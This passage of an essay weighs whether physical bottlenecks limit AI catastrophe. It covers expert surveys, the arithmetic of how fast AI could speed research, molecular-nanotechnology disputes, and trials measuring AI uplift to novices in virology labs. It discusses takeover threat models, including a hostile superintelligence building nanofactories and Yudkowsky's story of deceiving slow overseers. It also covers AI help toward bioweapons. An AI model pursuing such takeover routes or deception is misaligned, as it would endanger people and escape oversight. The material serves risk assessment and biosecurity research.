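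All of these surveys sampled AI researchers, and none sampled mechanical, chemical or manufacturing engineers as a group, so they can't show whether people who make physical things worry less about AI. Someone could find out fairly easily by asking both groups the AI Impacts question and how long some specific physical steps would take.

### Forecasters with good track records

Another way to judge people's opinions is by how often they have been right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 80 experts, mostly in AI, biological, nuclear or climate risk. They made forecasts, debated them in teams for months and then revised them.

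The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Both groups therefore considered such a catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction. The experts' estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of debate did little to narrow the difference.

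The superforecasters' low number gives engineers only limited support, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record on extinction. They do have a track record on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

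Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

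Todd's scoring may count one surprise as several missed forecasts, because mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenue all tend to beat their forecasts when AI improves faster than expected. Eighteen months is also a short period, and progress could be slower next year.

The forecasters' misses were mostly about what AI can do on a computer. Most had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd writes that they were right. An engineer would predict this, since the economy includes the factories, deliveries and building sites that software has to work through. Todd's results therefore give good reason to distrust anyone who expects AI's abilities to improve slowly, but much less reason to distrust someone who expects the physical world to change slowly.

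### When inexperience counts as evidence

Suppose a writer says that an AI could have a new enzyme made and tested within a week. If she supports this with delivery times and the growth rate of the cells, readers can check her reasons without knowing anything about her career. But if she gives only the estimate, they have to rely on her judgement, and it matters a lot whether she has ever had an enzyme made.

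To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a reader is 30% confident that a week is enough. An experienced biochemist would say "a week" 60% of the time if a week were enough and 10% of the time if it weren't. If she says it, the reader's confidence should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. A novice might be equally likely to say "a week" in either case, so her answer should leave the reader's confidence at 30%. Her opinion is then worthless as evidence, but her inexperience doesn't make it any less likely that a week is enough.

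Engineers who make the objection usually believe something stronger, that novices consistently underestimate how long physical work takes. Dullien's point about textbooks gives one reason to expect this bias, because people seldom publish their failed attempts. If the bias is real, readers can correct for it. For example, if inexperienced people tend to predict a third of the time a physical step takes, a predicted month should become three. This correction could be very important for anyone planning a response, but it changes only when the predicted harm would happen.

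Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, provides a real example. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that Mowshowitz quotes, he described what he thought some signatories privately had in mind. In this picture, automated factories build robots and data centres that double every three hours until they cover the continents. They would multiply about a thousandfold in 30 hours. Soares was describing a fear, not making a forecast, and he gave no reasons for the figure. An engineer who has spent a year getting one factory to work could reasonably dismiss that figure. But if each doubling took three years, the same growth would take 30 years, and the engineer would need a different argument to show that people were safe.

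The survey numbers are also judgements given without supporting arguments. The probability of extinction depends on whether someone builds a superintelligence, whether it then acts against people, and whether it can succeed physically. Suppose a researcher puts these at 50%, 20% and 50%, each assuming the ones before. The probability of all three is then 5%. The researcher's work on AI is relevant to whether a superintelligence gets built and, to some extent, how it would behave. It has very little to do with whether the superintelligence could succeed physically, which an engineer may well be better able to judge.

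Suppose an engineer persuades the researcher that the chance of physical success is 5% rather than 50%. The total falls from 5% to 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. This would be a very important correction, but it leaves a risk that most people would want to reduce. To reach LeCun's figure of below 0.01% through physical difficulty alone, the engineer would have to be more than 99.9% sure that a hostile superintelligence would fail. Years of work on circuit boards can't justify that confidence, which would require knowing about every route the AI might take, including biology and existing infrastructure.

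Soares also argues from engineering practice, saying that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, "it'd be closed immediately". Engineers do normally put the burden of proof on whoever builds a dangerous structure to show that it is safe. The comparison is a good argument for taking a disputed risk seriously, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk. Engineers have measured how bridges fail, can calculate the loads, and know roughly what closing one would cost, but nobody has comparable data on superintelligence.

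### The critics' own expertise

If a lack of relevant experience makes unargued judgements less credible, the same is true of the critics' judgements. Someone who has designed servers for decades knows how long it takes to debug a circuit board, but has no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in three years. Newport's description of AI coding, for example, was out of date within a year. Even AI researchers badly underestimated how soon AI would solve important open problems in mathematics. So an engineer's experience doesn't strengthen the argument that AI won't be able to do something because current models can't.

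Experience with hardware also covers only part of the physical world. A server designer isn't a microbiologist, as Cantrill admits, and a microbiologist may know nothing about power grids. Engineers learned how long things take by watching human teams with human working hours and limited budgets, and they are the best available judges of how long such teams need. But nobody has watched thousands of tireless AI planners direct a large workforce of people, so anyone's estimate of how much faster that would be is partly a guess.

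The critics are most reliable about steps they have done themselves, such as tracing a fault or starting up a production line. Their accounts of those steps deserve more weight than a theorist's guesses. On how fast AI is improving, AI researchers' views should count for more. Judging the risk requires combining both kinds of knowledge, and neither career prepares anyone to do that.

### Who gets heard

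Selection affects which opinions reach the public on both sides of the debate. People who think AI will matter enormously are more likely to work in AI, and those who fear it are more likely to join a safety team or attend a talk about it. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% for AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the mean among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers who ran the Harvard survey think the self-selected audience explains part of the difference, but the wording had also changed slightly and AI had advanced a lot between the two surveys.

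Sceptics, meanwhile, often stay out of the debate. *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky published much of his work, quotes a commenter called 1a3orn on why many machine-learning engineers ignore arguments for a high risk. According to 1a3orn, they see from a distance a field that has long disagreed about basics, makes few concrete predictions, and will carry on however well they criticise any one part of it, so they see little reason to engage. If 1a3orn is right, the written debate contains fewer objections than the profession has, and its readers would overestimate how convincing experts find the case.

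Some readers dismiss warnings from employees of AI companies as marketing, because the employees may gain financially if people believe their product is immensely powerful. But they would also lose if governments restricted their work, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. A possible motive to exaggerate is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong.

The engineers who make the objection are a selected group too. Those who write essays and give talks tend to have had memorable trouble with hardware and to have concluded that AI is not very dangerous. Engineers who had the same trouble but still worry about AI wouldn't appear in a collection of engineering objections. Hellman and Fisac, both professors of engineering, signed the statement on extinction. Nobody knows how many other engineers would agree with them, and a few critics can't show what engineers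 in general believe.

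## Can a superintelligence do without slow physical experiments?

Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the mistake he sees behind stories like the Bankless scenario. On The Technium, he defines it as the fallacy that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that someone who had read every paper in biology still couldn't work out how cells age, because nobody has done the experiments that would reveal it. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and the experimenter's intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, which takes as long as the real processes do.

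Kelly accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science, perhaps by a lot. In his 2008 post on The Technium, he denies only that discoveries would be instant, whether in the first minute, day or year. People who accept both points can still disagree widely about how much of the work is physical and how far better thinking can shrink that part.

### How much time faster thinking saves

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of Kelly's argument. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book on AI extinction, they describe a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

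The same calculation works for research. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let s be the factor by which thinking speeds up. Then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes ten years, that 70% of this is thinking and the rest is physical work, and that an AI thinks a thousand times as fast. The speed-up is 1/(0.3 + 0.0007), or about 3.3, so the project takes about three years. Nearly all of that is physical work, so an AI that thought a million times as fast would save less than three more days.

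If better design also cuts the physical work to a fifth, the speed-up becomes 1/(0.06 + 0.0007), or about 16, and the project takes a little over seven months.

Both sides would dispute these inputs. An engineer might say that thinking is only 30% of the work, which would lower the two speed-ups to 1.4 and 7. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably find a fifth much too cautious. But to finish the ten-year project in a week, roughly the pace of the Bankless scenario, the AI would have to cut three years of physical work to four and a half days, a reduction of about 250-fold, because the thinking would take the other two and a half days.

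Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways to reduce the time spent on slow experiments. A good reasoner may realise that old observations already answer the question, or find a quicker test that is nearly as reliable. It can run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. Sometimes it can build a device that works whichever of its guesses is right.

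If one of 1,000 designs works and each test takes a week because cells have to grow, testing the designs one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. If each test could rule out half of the remaining designs, ten weeks would be enough. A laboratory big enough to test all 1,000 at once would need one week. But the cells would still take a week to grow, so a project in which each experiment depends on the result of the last would need many weeks.

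Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people noticing a bottleneck and removing it. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, but it took 13, with most of the mapping done in the last two years by improved methods. That is a speed-up of 1.15, which is small by the formula's standards. Later progress is better evidence for their view, because laboratories can now sequence a human genome within a day, so the physical work itself has become thousands of times faster. But that progress took about two decades and new generations of machines.

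They also point to space probes. Engineers can't repair a probe by trial and error after launch, so they think much harder beforehand, and many probes work on their first flight. But before that flight, engineers spend months or years testing the parts on the ground by shaking, heating and chilling them and running them in vacuum chambers.

### How long has new technology taken?

Nikita Sokolsky tried to estimate the delay from history in *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. Some famous projects that built on decades of earlier work were very quick. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Sokolsky finds much longer delays where there was little to build on, such as 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced aircraft, 36 years from the first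 synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine, and 40 years from Einstein's paper on relativity to the atomic bomb. Since an AI would at first depend on people to carry out its experiments, he expects it to need at least 30 years before it could manage without them.

These figures depend heavily on the starting date chosen. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb less than seven years later. Sokolsky also counts 63 years between the first practical submarine and the first one to sink a warship, but a commenter under his essay objects that hardly anyone was working on submarines for much of that time. All of the delays also include human thinking, which is the part a superintelligence would shorten. With the illustrative inputs above, a 30-year delay would shrink to nine years, or to less than two if the AI also cut the physical work to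 a fifth.

Sokolsky also argues that research gets harder as a field matures. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that chipmakers needed 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep chips improving at the same rate. An AI would presumably face the same trend. But chipmakers kept up the pace for more than four decades by adding researchers, and a superintelligence would increase research effort far more than 18-fold.

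Sokolsky thinks Yudkowsky will probably be right in the long run, after an AI has spent decades persuading people to let it run their supply chains. He argues that the danger will be delayed, not that people are safe, and he hopes they will use the time to control what AI systems can do in the physical world.

### What existing data can reveal

Yudkowsky's main reply is that a better reasoner needs less new data because it gets more out of the data it has. In *That Alien Message* (2008) he imagines a world where one person in a thousand is as gifted as Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit of information per second, or about four million in a month and a half. People work out that the bits form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and from the difference between the two they start to infer the physics of the universe the pictures came from. The senders turn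 out to be slow and not very bright. Humanity learns to deceive them and eventually gets one of them to mix the ingredients of a nanomachine. By then, the exchange has lasted three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that this is wrong, or at least misleading.

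A rough calculation supports titotal. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest falls about two centimetres by the third frame. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's answer by roughly one part in a billion, so the two theories' predictions of the apple's position differ by less than the width of an atom, which no webcam can record. Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be one of the AI's hypotheses, not that the AI would know it was true. But building something that depends on the right theory requires knowing which one is right.

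Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a superintelligence can infer from data. One new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit that has no correlation with some quantity gives no information about it. A superintelligence therefore couldn't use unrelated data to deduce how a new material breaks. But he argues that the limit is very high, and that people badly underestimate how many things their data are correlated with.

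In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that a chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never imagine a ladder or a helicopter. He wondered whether superintelligence might surprise people in the same way, and then watched o3, an OpenAI model, work out where photographs had been taken. Shown a photograph of bare rocks on a mountain in Nepal, it correctly placed them just north-east of Gorak Shep, the nearest settlement. Shown one of an empty plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, it named the right region, though its exact guess was 110 miles off.

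o3 failed on other pictures. It couldn't tell where a student's bedroom was, it placed a patch of Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest, and it got the river in a picture of plain brown water only on its fourth guess. Alexander was slightly reassured, because the AI seemed to use clues that people can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky. o3 is an old model now, and newer ones might do better on the lawn, but no model can find a clue that isn't in the picture. o3's successes also depended on a great many photographs that people had already taken and labelled.

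Einstein is Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example of learning a lot from little data, and the example is a strong case of old data replacing a new experiment. They say the world waited eight years for an eclipse to test general relativity, but careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades before.

Einstein first predicted how far the sun would bend starlight in 1911, and his figure was half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915 by finishing general relativity, before anyone had measured the effect. He fixed the mistake without an experiment, but for four years even a physicist of his ability had a sensible argument for a wrong answer. An engineer who builds something on an untested calculation takes the same risk.

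The most recent version of the objection is that the data AI would need to learn most jobs don't exist. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI became good at programming because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work. An AI that learns only from these is like a chess program trained on commentary but no games. Reed says that learning more efficiently won't help if no relevant data exist.

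Zero is an exaggeration, because Moriarty's emails about diamond, described below, would teach a lot to anyone planning the same experiment, even though they only describe laboratory work. Reed also thinks AI systems will get the missing data when businesses use them throughout the economy, which would be slow but profitable, and which AI companies want anyway. He expects this to delay superintelligence, not prevent it.

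### Can simulation replace experiments?

If an AI could simulate matter well enough, it could run its experiments inside a computer. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky mentions AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It could do this because the rules of Go fully describe the game, and a computer can apply them perfectly millions of times.

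Physicists know the rules for ordinary matter too. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in atoms and molecules, and in principle it determines nearly everything about a material, but solving it exactly can require too much computing. Electrons affect one another, so an exact description needs a number for every possible combination of their positions. On a grid with K points in each of three dimensions, N electrons need K³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Even on a coarse grid with ten points in each dimension, describing them takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

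Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks the overall density of the electrons instead of every combination of positions. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. If a calculation takes one minute for 100 electrons, it takes about 17 hours for 1,000 and about two years for 10,000. A more accurate method, called GW, grows with the fourth power, so ten times as many electrons take 10,000 times as long. Even GW can be wrong by several per cent about basic electrical properties of simple crystals, including diamond.

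This rules out exact simulation of anything as large as a nanomachine, whoever writes the program, but simulation can still be useful because engineers seldom need exact answers. A rough calculation can reject 90 designs out of 100 and leave ten to test. A commenter suggested to Sokolsky that an AI could also choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict, even if they are bulkier than the best possible ones.

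A superintelligence could also learn shortcuts from data, as AlphaFold did. In 2008 Kelly mocked the idea that an AI would solve protein folding in a few hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, rather than by simulating the atoms. It replaced many future experiments only because it had those earlier results to learn from.

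Sokolsky objected in 2022 that AlphaFold couldn't handle proteins joined to other molecules, such as drugs or metals. AlphaFold 3 could do this by 2024. An objection based on what current software can't simulate may soon be out of date. It is safer to claim that some properties will always have to be measured, but nobody knows which ones.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The Bankless scenario depends on molecular nanotechnology, which scientists have debated for decades and tried in small part. Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines that would instead press reactive molecules together at exactly the right places, a process called mechanosynthesis. A machine that could build almost anything this way could also build copies of itself.

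Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, made two objections in 2001. To control a reaction, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes already position molecules precisely without them. In an exchange published in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, and that nobody can make steel or silicon chips with water-based chemistry. Drexler said that his machines would work without water. The two never agreed, and Drexler had no working machine to demonstrate, though Smalley had not shown that every design would fail.

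In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares take Drexler's side. They argue that living things prove tiny self-copying factories are possible, since algae run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. They also think engineers could do much better than nature, because evolution has to work by small changes that are each useful in themselves. This favours proteins, which are easy to alter but weak compared with diamond.

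They admit that none of this shows that an early superintelligence could build such machines. Their best guess is that it could, because the problem looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and the testing shouldn't take very long. In the formula's terms, they are guessing that p is close to 1 and that the physical remainder is small, but they don't estimate either number. They also say that the main argument of their book doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

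titotal looked into what happened when people tried to build it, in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" turned out to be Yudkowsky's own. The earliest use that titotal could find online was a tweet of his from 2021, and Google Scholar had no examples at all. But there was real research on building with diamond. A group called the Nanofactory Collaboration began work in the early 2000s and hoped to be selling nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all of its members were theorists.

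In one study, researchers simulated a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms stuck to the surface easily, but the tool tended to take them with it when it pulled away, much as Smalley had feared. It failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip. In a later, more advanced simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Only an experiment could settle which simulation was closer to the truth.

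One team of experimenters, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. They spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of its surface. Their microscope moves an extremely fine tip over the atoms, and the tip keeps losing its shape. On silicon, the researchers can often repair the tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch on its surface. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

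One small team giving up after ten months is weak evidence that the task is impossible, but it is better evidence about where the difficulty was. Years of calculations about the best tool for placing carbon didn't help, because nobody could see the surface well enough to tell whether a tool had worked. titotal thinks a theorist could easily miss a problem like this. Moriarty partly foresaw it, warning in 2004, before he joined, that even the project's simplest reaction was almost impossible in practice. An AI that had read his warning might have avoided those ten months of work by starting with silicon or proteins.

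It would then have met the problems of silicon or proteins, many of which nobody has written about because nobody has got that far. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* argues in general terms that a new kind of machine involves physics that no one has measured, so no designer can avoid doing some experiments to learn how the world works.

In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and chemists now routinely fold DNA into chosen shapes. But nobody has built a machine that can assemble a wide range of objects atom by atom, let alone one that can copy itself.

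Yudkowsky's own case for AI risk relies on how hard it is to get new technology right without practice. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that people could learn to make superintelligence safe if they had unlimited attempts, as scientists usually do, but that the first serious failure would kill everyone. An AI that needed its first nanofactory to work would have a similar problem. It would be much better at design than people, and it could quietly reorder a failed batch of protein, whereas people could not try again after extinction. But each extra batch would give people another chance to notice, like the failed moves Dullien describes in wargames.

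### Better designs and fewer tests

AI systems can now do some of the design work that this argument is about. For example, specialised biology models can design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, though many of the designs fail in testing.

A 10% success rate per design is poor for a single attempt, but quite good for anyone who can test many designs at once. If the designs succeed or fail independently, 20 of them give an 88% chance of at least one success, and 40 give almost 99%. A laboratory can test 40 proteins together, so one round of experiments might replace years of searching.

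A nanofactory would be much harder, because a molecular machine would have to do far more than bind to a target, and many new parts would have to work at once. If it had ten parts and each had a 10% chance of working the first time, the chance that all ten would work is one in ten billion. The AI would do far better to test each part separately, which might take 400 tests, and then test the parts together. Oxide's engineers found many of their faults at that last stage, where two components met.

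An AI that chooses its experiments well may need fewer of them, but that doesn't make any of them shorter. If a biology project needs four experiments instead of ten and each takes three months, the work still takes a year unless the experiments can run side by side.

Testing a drug can take years after AI has helped design it. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. By the company's account, it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate molecule, which it announced in early 2021. Nature Medicine published the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients in 2025, more than four years later, and regulators normally want a larger trial before they approve a drug. If an AI had done the design in an afternoon, the trial results would have come only about a year and a half sooner.

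Much of that time goes to showing that the drug is safe and works better than nothing. An AI building a weapon could ignore side effects and would not need a regulator's approval. But it would still have to find out whether the weapon worked, and for a new biological or mechanical design that usually means trying it. Rentosertib's timeline is therefore a good guide to how soon AI will cure diseases, but a much worse one to how long a malicious project would take.

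### Estimates that hardly anyone has made

Almost everyone in this debate guesses at the size of the physical part. Denain and Ho (2026) noticed the same gap in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, written for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. They find it quite plausible that AI will improve very rapidly once it automates AI research.

Denain and Ho are less sure about what people predict will happen next. They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects superhuman AIs to develop "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Whether she is right depends on how hard those technologies are to develop, and Denain and Ho say almost nobody is working this out. Economists have estimated how much AI could raise growth, but it is hard to tell from a growth rate whether anyone can build a nanofactory. The only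 public exception they could think of was Damon Binder's estimate of how quickly an economy with plenty of robots could multiply its solar power.

Denain and Ho propose that engineers take one technology at a time, sketch a detailed route to it, and ask how long the route would take with different kinds of AI. For example, they might start with a vast number of AIs that match human experts and work at human speed, then make them a hundred times as fast. Denain and Ho think the exercise is useful despite the objection that a superintelligence would find routes no human could foresee. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones certainly could. If the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, anyone who still expects nanotechnology that soon would have to say what the smarter AIs could do that the expert-level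 ones couldn't.

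## Does the need for hands-on laboratory skill limit biological harm?

Researchers have tested the engineering objection most directly in biology. In a trial in the summer of 2025, they put novices in a real laboratory, gave half of them AI and counted how many succeeded. The trial measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as web search. areoform cited this trial in the comment about "industrial illiteracy".

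By then, AI models were starting to do very well on biology tests. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do anything new in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical material.

### Lessons from weapons programmes

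The idea that the need for practical skill protects people comes largely from history. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the proliferation scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the large American and Soviet programmes, smaller ones in Iraq and South Africa, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that money, equipment and written instructions did not guarantee results. When the Soviet programme moved a process to a new site, the staff there needed years to get it working, even with help from people who had done it before. Secrecy made this worse because it kept scientists away from colleagues who might have spotted their mistakes. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its biological attacks failed, and it used nerve gas, a chemical weapon, to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

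This is close to what Dullien says about chipmaking, and it is good evidence that reading is not enough. But the staff of these programmes already had basic laboratory skills. They mostly lacked judgement, good management and a team that had solved the same problems before. AI might supply some of that, since a secretive group could ask a model questions it would never dare ask an outside expert.

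In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object to treating all tacit knowledge as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, by their estimate, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they don't think basic skill is one, because so many people acquire it. American universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

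Their conclusion also depends on the claim that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check this because nobody responsible would publish the details. The failures of well-staffed programmes give some reason to doubt the claim.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hands-on studies of uplift used to be small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest and longest study so far, by the non-profit Active Site.

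Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff taught them to work safely and gave them goals, but no instructions. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The graders didn't know which group each sample came from.

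Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%).

With so few finishers, the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten AI users would have finished, against five in the other group. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven, so the difference would not have been statistically significant. Reaching the usual 5% standard would have required 13 AI users to finish, though two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds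 of success. The result therefore rules out AI turning novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit.

Other measures suggest that AI gave some benefit. In one core task, growing human cells, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

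After seeing how few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with AI making success about a quarter less likely. The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This estimate is more sensitive than the count of finishers, but it depends on the model's assumptions. It also draws much of its information from the easier tasks, so it is better evidence that AI helps people get started than that it helps them finish.

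Hong and colleagues expected the cell task to be hard because it requires people to keep everything sterile and judge the health of cells by eye, skills that students usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some skills that are hard to put into words may be fairly easy to pick up from a video.

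### The virologists' forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts that 12% of novices would complete the tasks without AI and 27% would with it. Most forecasters overestimated how well novices would do on their own, and overestimated how much AI would help them by a much wider margin.

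The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the exact differences are unreliable. But the virologists had the most experience of this kind of work and underestimated its difficulty the most, perhaps because experts forget how much they once had to learn. Engineers who make the objection were right that laboratory work is harder than people expect, but these forecasts are evidence against the view that hands-on experience keeps people from underestimating physical difficulty.

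The trial's results changed the forecasters' median estimate of the risk only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was their estimate of the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. (Whether any pandemic could cause extinction is a separate question.) The estimate would have risen to 0.7% if, in a hypothetical repeat of the trial, 25% of AI users had finished, compared with 5% of the others. The forecasters therefore thought a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would only roughly double the risk. This makes sense if factors other than novices' lack of skill, such as the rarity of people who want to cause an outbreak, do more to prevent one.

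Forecasters expected 7% of AI users to finish in a real repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Those figures could prove too low, as many forecasts of AI progress have.

### Answers on a screen

A study of computer-based tasks, also from February 2026, found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers worked at or with SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models.

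Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often scored even higher when they worked alone, so the novices were sometimes making the answers worse.

The multiplier makes the novices sound more competent than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. (The ratio of those figures is about 3.4, which differs from the reported multiplier, presumably because Zhang and colleagues averaged the results differently.) People who are wrong five times out of six would struggle to carry out a long project, even with perfect laboratory technique.

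It is tempting to put the two multipliers side by side, 4.16 on a computer and 1.4 in the laboratory, and to blame the difference on clumsy hands. But clumsiness alone can't explain it. Suppose a novice succeeds only with a correct plan and the skill to carry it out:

chance of success = chance of a correct plan × chance of carrying it out

Suppose AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 80%. If half of the people with a correct plan can carry it out, the chance of success rises from 10% to 40%. If only one in ten can, it rises from 2% to 8%. Both are fourfold increases, because poor hands-on skill makes success rarer with and without AI but doesn't change the ratio between the two. So either the novices without AI already had adequate plans, or the AI users' plans were not much better.

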